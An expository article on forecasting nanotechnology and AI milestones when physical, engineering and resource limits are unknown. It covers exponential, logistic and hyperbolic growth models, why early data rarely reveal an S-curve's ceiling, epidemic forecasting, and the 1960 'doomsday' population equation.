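# Forecasting Nanotechnology and AI Milestones When the Physical and Engineering Limits Are Unknown

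## What a milestone forecast assumes about limits

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques will be able to do, and often by what date. It became an established field after the Second World War, as the American military began to follow technical trends. One early example was *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey by the US Army Air Forces. Much of the field deals with milestones. A milestone is a stated level of capability or performance whose arrival date someone wants to forecast, such as a rocket that reaches orbit or a computer program that can do a day of an engineer's work.

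Molecular manufacturing and highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could each change a whole economy. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed use of machinery to build products by placing molecules one at a time. Milestones in both technologies are hard to date because progress may run into constraints that nobody has met yet. A constraint is anything that slows or stops progress, such as a law of physics, an unsolved engineering problem or a scarce resource. Anyone who names a year for a milestone is assuming something about these constraints, even if only that none of them will matter before then.

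### Possible, how far, and when

Forecasts often merge the questions of whether something is possible, how far it can go, and when it will arrive. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

By 1903, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown from basic principles that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach Earth orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks, guidance system or launch site, according to a book review on Fourmilab, the website of the programmer John Walker. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, but nothing in Tsiolkovsky's argument would have given a reader in 1903 reason to predict that date over 1920 or 2020.

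One working example is enough to show that something is possible, even if it is slow or expensive. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American government's nanotechnology programme, describes an example from lithography, the process chip makers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Researchers covered a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, then removed chosen atoms with an electrical current from a very sharp metal tip. In 2004, scientists in Australia used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. *A Matter of Size* concluded that no fundamental physical barrier prevents atomic-scale lithography.

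The limits of a technology are quantitative, and a laboratory demonstration may provide little evidence of what they are. The same committee considered proposals for factories that would assemble goods from molecules. Such a factory would be practical for large objects only if it made very few errors, ran very fast and wasted almost no energy. Theorists can calculate values for error rate, speed and energy efficiency, but the committee judged that nobody could reliably predict the values real systems would eventually attain, partly because experimenters had yet to demonstrate many of the key underlying ideas.

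The date of a milestone depends on how quickly the work has been going, how much money and how many people go into it, and whether anyone will still want the result at the price. Physics is of little help in estimating these. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but as the National Research Council pointed out, it does not show how to build one.

Anyone who forecasts that a milestone will arrive in 2040 is also claiming that it is possible and that the ceiling, the level at which the quantity stops growing, is at or above the milestone. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone can be certain that a milestone is possible without knowing even which century it will arrive in.

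A forecast also depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. By 2006 someone had already patterned silicon one atom at a time, but factories had not, and the committee saw a vast gap between the two. A usable milestone therefore has to specify the scale, the reliability and, usually, the cost.

### Kinds of constraint

The Fourmilab review divides technological goals into those people have already achieved, those the laws of physics rule out, and a huge remainder that people could achieve if they worked out how and could afford it. Forecasters' measurements can also run out, which is a difficulty unrelated to the technology itself.

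Physical law is the firmest constraint. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and no future design will send a message across a room faster than that.

Engineering constraints are problems for which nobody yet has a working solution, and a change of method can remove them. One example is self-assembly, in which molecules drift in a fluid and lock together into a structure on their own. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal error rises with the number of parts. If each join goes wrong once in 10,000 times, a structure with 100 joins comes out right about 99% of the time, but one with 100,000 joins comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Cooling the fluid reduces the errors but soon makes assembly unacceptably slow. Living cells and factories can still build very complicated things because they sort and purify components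 between stages.

High cost or a lack of resources can stop a project that physics allows and engineers understand. The Fourmilab review gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, which someone could almost certainly build with unlimited funds and a few decades.

Limits of the measuring instrument affect only what forecasters can observe. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives each system a time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks, but AI systems could keep improving beyond that point. METR has since raised the limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated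 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks that would take people far longer.

A milestone forecast depends heavily on whether the constraint is a physical law, an engineering problem or a budget. A physical law can make a milestone impossible or set a permanent ceiling. An engineering problem mostly affects the date, though it can look like a ceiling until someone solves it, and a budget can grow. People have often mistaken one kind of constraint for another. *Unbounding the Future*, a book on nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute hosts online, describes how learned men dismissed heavier-than-air flight, and later flight to the Moon, because they confused the limits of their own technology with the limits of the possible. The book adds that physical limits are still real, and that some of them probably lie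 where experts now place them.

### Three growth equations

Many forecasts are based on a growth equation, and choosing the equation means making an assumption about limits. Below, y is the quantity of interest, such as a computer's speed, t is time, and dy/dt is the rate at which y is rising at time t.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period:

dy/dt = ry

Here r is the percentage rate, written as a fraction. The doubling time is constant at about 0.69 divided by r (the exact numerator is the natural logarithm of 2), or roughly seven years at 10% a year. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by more than a million. A thousandfold improvement therefore takes about ten years if the doubling time is one year, and about seventy if it is seven. An exponential curve eventually passes every level, but its value on any date is finite.

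Logistic growth starts out exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling, which gives the curve the shape of a stretched S. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the equation in 1838 to describe populations:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracket is the fraction of K that remains. When y is 1% of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and barely slows growth. At half of K, the percentage growth rate is half of r, and at 90% of K it is a tenth of r. The halfway mark is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. The curve then keeps approaching K without reaching it, so K is called a horizontal asymptote.

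In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size:

dy/dt = ay²

Dividing both sides by y gives a percentage growth rate of ay, so each time the quantity doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. With y starting at 1 and a equal to 0.1 per year, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within 10 years, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at year 10, which means it rises without limit as it approaches that date. The date on which a fitted curve goes to infinity is called its singularity date.

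The table below shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow by about 10% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 148 | 60 | no value after year 10 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 | no value after year 10 |

After a year the three curves differ by less than one percent, and the exponential and logistic columns are still close after nine, which suggests that a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. If the milestone is 1,000, the exponential curve reaches it in year 69 and the hyperbolic curve reaches it about four days before the end of year 10. The logistic curve never reaches it, because its ceiling is below 1,000. A forecaster who picks an equation has therefore in effect assumed how far growth can go before estimating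 when the milestone will arrive.

### Ways of making the forecast

The most direct method is to fit a curve to past data and read off the date at which it crosses the milestone. The National Research Council did this for lithography. Chip factories in 2006 could make wires as narrow as 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the committee estimated that if the smallest dimension in mass production kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. Eight halvings would take 90 nanometres down to about 0.35, roughly the size of an atom. Cotra (2026) sets out a similar calculation for AI in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The longest time horizon was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so another year at that rate would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours.

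Extending a trend to a milestone assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue to do so, and that no new constraint will take hold before the milestone. The committee's own example gives a reason to doubt this. The silicon transistor, which made shrinking worthwhile, stops working as it nears atomic size, so funding for further shrinking might depend on inventions that nobody had foreseen. Fitting a logistic curve removes the assumption of limitless growth, but it assumes that the data are good enough to locate the ceiling.

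A forecaster can instead model the process that produces the trend. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for the computation used to train AI systems, which had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that multiplies it by about 4,000 in six years. To see whether such growth could last until 2030, the group examined four possible constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing capacity, training data, and the "latency wall", a speed limit set by unavoidable delays within the computation. The advantage of a process model is that its assumptions about limits are explicit, so critics can challenge each one. The forecast still depends on the list of limits being complete. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, lists other things that could push growth off its trend, including a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and the automation of research itself, which could speed up progress.

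Analysing a design means using known physics, rather than the historical record, to work out what a device could do before anyone can build it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular manufacturing, calls this exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says its subject is "the timeless implications of known physical law", as distinct from the time-bound consequences of what people do. His model is Tsiolkovsky's rocket. The analyst assumes that present-day physics is reliable under the conditions in which the device would work, and that the design has no fatal flaw that only a prototype would expose. The analysis also takes the necessary engineering skill and money as given, so it can help establish what is possible and how far it can go, but not when it will happen. The Oxford Martin School's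 *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announces a lecture by Drexler, claims only that physics and engineering can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions" about future technology.

The remaining method is to ask experts. A survey may just collect their dates. In the Delphi method, a panel answers a questionnaire in two or more rounds, and between rounds an organiser shows the members a summary of the group's answers and reasons so that they can revise their own. Anyone who relies on the results assumes that people who know a field's current problems can also judge those it has not reached yet. The experts' views about limits affect their answers, but a list of years does not show those views. Two experts may both answer 2045, one because she thinks the engineering is easy but funding is scarce, the other because he thinks the engineering is hard but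 funding is plentiful.

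## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling of an S-curve

Fitting a logistic curve to data means estimating the growth rate r, the ceiling K and the date of the inflection point. If all the data come from before the inflection point, the fit usually estimates r well but K poorly. Fitting software often returns a precise-looking K anyway, and people have relied on such fits to predict when oil production would peak and when epidemics would end.

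### How little the ceiling slows early growth

The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve is r(1 − y/K), so a quantity with r = 0.5 a year is still growing at 0.45 a year when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, K. This small decline is the only information about K in early data. To detect it, a forecaster has to compare growth rates from two short stretches of the record, each calculated from the difference between imperfect measurements.

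The forecaster doesn't know r in advance either, and a slightly wrong r can hide most of the decline in growth rate. A logistic curve with r = 0.5 takes 4.8 years to climb from 1% to 10% of its ceiling. An exponential curve with a growth rate of 0.48, which has no ceiling, can pass through the same two points and never differ from the logistic by more than 2.6% between them. If each measurement is off by about 5%, a handful of data points will not show which curve they came from.

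### When an unknown ceiling matters

Suppose an exponential curve and a logistic curve share the same early path, and let E be the value of the exponential on some date. The value of the logistic on that date is

y = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is tiny compared with K, the two are almost equal. The exponential reaches a milestone M when E = M. The logistic reaches it when E = M/(1 − M/K), which is a larger number and so takes longer to arrive. At growth rate r the extra time is

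delay = −ln(1 − M/K) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a quantity that starts at about 1 with r = 0.5 a year. The milestone is 100, which the exponential reaches after 9.2 years.

| Ceiling | Milestone as a share of the ceiling | Delay in years | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.02 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| 200 | 50% | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| 111 | 90% | 4.6 | 13.8 |
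| 101 | 99% | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 100 or less | 100% or more | no arrival | never |

A forecaster who ignored a ceiling of 1,000 would misdate the milestone by less than three months. With a ceiling of 101, the error would be nine years, and with a ceiling of 100, the curve would never reach the milestone. Early data are little help in distinguishing these cases. After three years, the curve with a ceiling of 101 is at 4.3, and the curve with a ceiling of 10,000 is at 4.5.

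An unknown ceiling therefore matters a great deal when forecasting a milestone near it, but very little for one far below it. If someone can show by other means, such as a physical calculation, that the ceiling, K, is at least ten times the milestone, there is little reason to estimate K.

The date of the inflection point is less sensitive to the ceiling. The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling when E = K, so doubling K delays the inflection point by only ln 2/r, which is 1.4 years in this example. A tenfold error in K moves it by 4.6 years. When a quantity is growing fast, a forecaster can therefore badly misjudge its ceiling and still be roughly right about when its growth will begin to slow.

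### Fits to simulated data

The obvious test is to take a known S-curve, add random errors to points along it, and see whether a fit to the early points recovers the ceiling. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, did this some 35,000 times, varying the size of the errors and the length of the record. They offered a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the figures as 40,000 fits and 95% confidence.)

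An error of 20% would be good enough for many purposes. But data that cover half of the range extend to about the inflection point, and a forecaster can't tell whether the data reach that far without already knowing the ceiling.

In 2020 Constance Crozier published an animation showing the same problem. She generated noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve as each new point came in. The fit was very poor during the exponential phase and still wrong when growth had become roughly linear. It settled on the true curve only once the data had started to level off.

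In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook (2025) sampled a curve with a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. He picked 16 random times and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the curve's values. He had planned to repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of estimated ceilings, but the software could not find a best fit with points between times −5 and −2, where the curve climbs to 12% of its ceiling, or with points up to the inflection point. With points up to time 2, where the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Using more points narrowed these ranges, but the software still could not find a best fit in the two earlier cases.

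The failures occur because an exponential curve with a suitable growth rate stays within 0.02 of Cook's logistic curve up to the inflection point. That difference is less than half the typical error on a point, so a very wide range of ceilings fit the points almost equally well.

The errors in Cook's data stay the same size throughout, so at time −5 they are about seven times as large as the quantity itself. Errors in a record of technical performance are often closer to a fixed percentage of the current value, which makes the early points more useful than they are in Cook's set-up. But this difference doesn't explain the poor results of his later fits. At 88% of the ceiling, an error of 0.05 is only about 6% of the current value, and some estimates of the ceiling were still 70% too high.

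### Slowdowns that are not logistic

All of these tests gave the forecaster the right formula. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argue that in practice nobody knows the formula either, and that this can make the ceiling impossible to find even with perfect data. They write the growth of a general S-curve as

dy/dt = r × H(y) × y

The damping function H is close to 1 when y is near zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling, K. For a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K, so growth is slightly damped from the beginning. Three exact measurements would therefore be enough, in theory, to determine the whole curve.

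Damping can also begin late. In one of their examples, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to 0, so growth is purely exponential up to the halfway point. Two such curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 are identical until the quantity reaches 0.5, and even infinitely many error-free measurements below that level could not tell them apart. Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable when different values of it would produce the same data.

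Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a contagion in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In one version, 80% of the larger group was immune. In the other, nobody in the larger group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious instead of one. The two case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged strongly. New products may spread in a similar way, because the first buyers often differ from the majority who come later. If so, sales to enthusiasts don't show how many others will ever buy.

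Fitting a logistic curve to early data still produces an estimate of the ceiling, K, but only because the logistic formula assumes a fixed relationship between the beginning of the curve and its end. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

They also found that early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling. Before the inflection point, a fit tends to place that point close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. As growth continues, the estimated ceiling rises with it. They give oil as an example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept forecasting an imminent peak after him, while production continued to rise. Not all of these forecasters fitted S-curves directly, but they had plenty of data and good reason to believe the supply was finite. In another example,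 a July 2020 paper used a logistic model to forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. The actual number was at least ten times as high.

### What error ranges and prior knowledge add

A forecaster could accept that the ceiling K is uncertain and report a range. The blog post *Uncertainty when forecasting s-curves* (Jeremy, 2020) extended Crozier's demonstration in this way, mainly using the bootstrap. Jeremy fitted a curve to the early points and recorded each point's deviation from it. He then created many artificial data sets by adding randomly chosen deviations back onto the fitted curve, and fitted a new curve to each. The middle 95% of the resulting forecasts formed the range.

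Jeremy's bootstrap intervals began to contain the true curve once he had about 30% of the data, a little before the inflection point and around when the curve's height first exceeded the typical error. The intervals did better than a single best fit can, but he tried only one curve and one kind of noise, and he knew that the curve was logistic. A bootstrap interval accounts for measurement error but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

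Bayesian methods let the forecaster add outside knowledge as a prior, which specifies how likely each value is before any data arrive. A prior guarantees an answer even where Cook's software failed to produce one, though the answer may depend little on the data. A reader of Cook's post fitted a Bayesian model to 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. The model estimated the growth rate accurately, with a 90% interval of 0.91 to 1.01 and a true value of 1. The data still poorly constrained the ceiling and the inflection date, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces nearly the same early data.

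Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate beforehand improves estimates of the ceiling. They took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and repeated the exercise 500 times. Their prior treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They concluded that knowing the dynamics improves the forecast.

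This is weak evidence. The average of the prior is exactly 1, so a forecaster with no data would have given the correct answer. Knowing the growth rate also did not make the estimates more consistent, as their standard deviation was 0.19 with it and 0.14 without it. A prior from 0 to 20 would have been a harder test, and closer to the situation of someone forecasting a new technology.

Independent knowledge of the ceiling, K, helps much more. If a product can reach at most every household in a country, the number of households sets an upper bound on K that doesn't depend on the sales data. With both K and r fixed, the early data are enough to estimate the inflection date. Where no such bound exists, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of K as a lower bound. They would reverse this advice if there were reason to expect strong damping from the very beginning.

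### Modis's defence of S-curves

Theodore Modis has defended S-curve forecasting for decades and, by his own count, has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he treats logistic growth as a natural law that governs anything that multiplies while competing for a limited resource, which ecologists would call a niche. In his view, a niche that has begun to fill will go on filling, so a forecaster can predict from a partly completed curve where it will end.

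Modis says this requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply, a niche of finite size, and competition for it. The species must also stay the same over time, so he considers the Soviet Union a better candidate than the United States, where immigration kept changing the population. If these conditions are not met, he accepts a good fit to a large section of an S-curve as evidence that growth is logistic, but such evidence comes too late for an early forecast.

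The forecast also holds only under "natural circumstances", by which Modis means the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked whether competitors had done so before. They always had, so the curve already reflected the effect of such launches, but it would not reflect the effect of a kind of event absent from the data, such as a nuclear war.

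Modis says that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that he compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, an error he considers within the expected range. The choice of what to measure can matter even more. He fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative version because he saw the company as filling a niche that might be half full, which is a judgement he made about the ceiling before fitting the curve.

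Modis's conditions are reasonable, but they exclude most of the cases where a forecaster wants to discover an unknown limit. A constraint that nobody has met yet is absent from the historical record, so it falls outside his natural circumstances. The species may not stay the same either. Modis describes how S-curves follow one another as new technologies replace old ones, so the ceiling of one method can lie far below the ceiling of the task it performs. In a record of AI time horizons, for example, it is hard to say what the stable species would be, because developers keep changing how they build the systems.

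### Epidemics, where the limiting process is understood

Epidemics meet Modis's conditions about as well as anything does, because infections multiply and compete for a limited number of people who can still catch the disease. The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people (those who have recovered or died). New infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number of infectious people, so the spread slows as susceptible people run out.

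The size of the population limits the total number of infections. In the model, if everyone is susceptible at the start and people mix evenly, infections begin to decline once a share of 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people that one infected person infects at the beginning.

R₀ is hard to estimate early because it is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate, whereas early growth depends on the infection rate minus the recovery rate, and many pairs of numbers have the same difference but different ratios. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) simulated an epidemic among 10 million people with an R₀ of 3. Over 1,000 repetitions, its estimates of R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though it assumed that the population size and the share of cases detected were known and used data up to the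 time when more than half the population had been infected. By the formula above, these values give thresholds of 47% and 80% of the population, when the true figure is 67%. The exact range means little because the noise level was chosen for illustration, but only the difference between the two rates, not their ratio, could be estimated reliably.

Timing is easier to estimate than size, as the arithmetic of the inflection point suggests. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much a forecaster could expect to learn about each feature of a simulated outbreak as daily data came in. The date and height of the peak became clear sooner than R₀ or the final number of infections. Collecting 40 observations instead of 10 before the peak added little.

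Real epidemics are harder to forecast because people react to them. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model that included lockdown to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring infections to a peak. Infections did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its restrictions on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak does not by itself show that the forecast was bad. Castro and colleagues then repeated the forecast with artificial data that contained no errors, and the predicted outcomes still varied widely.

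England's Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22 was close to an ideal test of early forecasting, since modellers already had tested models and daily national data. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak…*, later refitted one of those models using the data available at five-day intervals during the wave. The growth rate was clear within weeks. The height of the peak also depended on how long people stayed infectious, how many were still susceptible and how often infection led to hospital, none of which could be determined from early data. Fits to data up to mid-December that assumed Omicron otherwise resembled the earlier Delta variant projected more than 20,000 hospital admissions a day, far more than occurred. Most projections did not capture the true peak until the model had data up to 11 January, and admissions were visibly starting to fall by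 the middle of that month. Part of the reason was a change in behaviour around 13 December, which roughly halved Omicron's growth advantage over Delta.

The largest set of scored forecasts shows the same weakness at turning points. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made up to four weeks ahead. The 95% intervals, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time, did so less than half the time during the growth phases of three major waves. Forecasts of a further increase were most common in the weeks when cases were peaking. At state level, only 7 of 22 models did better than a baseline that held weekly cases at the last week's level for the next month.

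Forecasts from early data have sometimes succeeded. *Understanding the early dynamics of the 2014 porcine epidemic diarrhea virus (PEDV)* describes an outbreak among pigs in Ontario, for which a model fitted to only three generations of infection projected 41 cases in total, against 37 observed by the end of April. The model includes a term for control measures that slow the spread from the start, so even the earliest data contained some information about that slowing. However, this was a single small outbreak.

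A harder case was Poland in early 2021, where two teams anticipated a downturn in COVID-19 cases. Both used detailed simulations of individual people and drew heavily on the effects of earlier Polish restrictions, so they already had evidence of what slowed the growth. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* calls their success "a rather rare exception".

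## Growth curves that reach infinity on a fixed date

A hyperbola fitted to past data reaches infinity on a particular date, called the singularity date, so it has no ceiling to estimate. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the curve must diverge from the data before then. The best-known example, a fit to world population, has a singularity date of 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

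Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, suggested that the opposite might hold for people. Animals that cannot communicate well compete with one another for food and space. People can cooperate, and a larger population may cooperate more effectively against hunger, disease and other hazards. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the population N:

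dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. The solution is

N = C / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the singularity date, which they named "doomsday", and C is a constant that sets the scale.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and discarded figures that looked like copies of one another. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave these values:

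- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- C = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%, over a period that included several technological revolutions. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, which is the dy/dt = ay² case of hyperbolic growth.

The stated error puts the singularity date between May 2021 and May 2032, so there was no scientific basis for choosing Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

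Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that the date was stable. They calculated that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. But this 4% is a share of calendar time, and a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times within it.

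### Why the curve blows up

The equation dy/dt = ay² is easiest to solve by following 1/y instead of y. By the chain rule, 1/y changes at the rate −(1/y²) × dy/dt, which equals −a. So 1/y falls in a straight line:

1/y = 1/y₀ − at

where y₀ is the starting value. A falling straight line reaches zero at t = 1/(ay₀), and when 1/y is zero, y is infinite.

Weaker feedback only postpones the singularity. If dy/dt = ay^(1+b), then 1/y^b falls linearly and reaches zero at t = 1/(aby₀^b), where y becomes infinite. Any b above zero gives a finite date. If b is zero, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity, so a small error in estimating b can determine whether the forecast contains a singularity.

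In the squared case, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the current growth rate. A quantity growing at 2% a year has 50 years left, and each doubling uses up half of the remaining time. For the fitted population curve the fraction is 0.503. (The 1960 paper prints 0.445, which does not agree with its own general formula.)

The dates when world population doubled give a simple check. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) puts the population at 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022.

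| Doubling | Years predicted by the fitted curve | Actual years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion, from 1805 | 112 | 121 |
| 2 to 4 billion, from 1926 | 51 | 48 |
| 4 to 8 billion, from 1974 | 27 | 48 |

Two successive doublings of equal length are what exponential growth produces, so the acceleration had ended.

### How long the curve matched the population

The next table sets the fitted equation beside United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

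| Year | Fitted curve | Actual population | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

For more than thirty years after publication, the population was ahead of the curve. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* (listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the singularity date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The curve overtook the population at about that time. By 1997 the curve was at 6.3 billion, while Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* gave the population as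 5.8 billion.

The equation's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. On the fitted curve, the rate rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* reports that the actual rate reached a record 2.1% in the 1960s and then fell. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the population above the curve, and the curve took about two decades to catch up after the growth rate began to fall. Anyone who checked only the total population could therefore have believed in the equation until the 1990s, long after the growth rate had stopped rising.

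The population stopped following the curve because births fell. Hart reports that women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, while annual births have dropped from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper considers smaller families. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and proposed a deliberate control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat". Families then made almost exactly the change they had specified, though the population is still growing. Hart gives a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

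### Why the fit had to fail before 2026

The equation leaves out every real constraint on population. As the curve steepens, it predicts faster growth than these constraints allow, and it stops fitting the data when the first of them takes effect.

Even a forecaster who fully accepted the equation could have calculated in 1960 that it would probably fail at least thirty years before its singularity date. At the 1960 birth rate of 32 per thousand people, a population with no deaths would grow by 3.2% a year. The fitted curve passes that rate at the end of 1995, so it could continue beyond then only if people began having more children. By 2020 it required growth of 14% a year, or four and a half times the 1960 birth rate even if nobody died.

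This calculation gives a latest plausible date for the failure but does not identify the cause. People who worried about population in 1960 mostly expected famine. The paper dismissed famine and pointed to lack of space. Growth slowed while food and land could still support more people.

### Whether the authors meant it as a forecast

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) treats the date as a prediction that turned out "dead wrong". Some early readers also took it as a prediction. In a 1961 newspaper column, the physicist Keay told New Zealanders that, according to a scientific forecast, there would soon be standing room only.

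Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). On his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules cannot predict a system that adapts, and to urge people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). He credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's innovation in modelling, its successful predictions and its eventual failure, but says the retrospective misses the humour.

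Rocha's recollection is decades old and comes from an admirer, but evidence from the time suggests that the date was at least conditional. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described the calculation as showing what would happen if people avoided large-scale disaster, had unlimited food and kept multiplying ever faster. The paper's subtitle makes reaching infinity conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The 1962 reply to critics was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

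Even so, the paper was partly serious. It claimed that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations, which has held up fairly well so far. The curve was probably meant seriously as a description of the past, and the date as the absurd result of extending it. But because the date is conditional on the trend continuing, it cannot be proved wrong if the trend stops, and the equation gives no probability that it will stop.

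### The singularity date as a deadline

If a quantity has grown hyperbolically, whatever has been driving the acceleration must stop doing so by the singularity date, because the quantity would otherwise become infinite.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, examine 12,000 years of population growth and find that it changed from accelerating to slowing around 1970. That was about a decade after the doomsday paper and about 56 years before the date on which that paper predicted population would become infinite.

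*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits world economic output for the years 1 to 1973 to a hyperbola that rises with the square of 1/(t₀ − t). The fit is almost perfect, and the curve reaches infinity at t₀, which is 23 July 2005. For the year 2000, the equation gives about $560 trillion at 1990 prices, roughly fifteen times the actual figure. Actual output had begun to fall below the curve about three decades before t₀.

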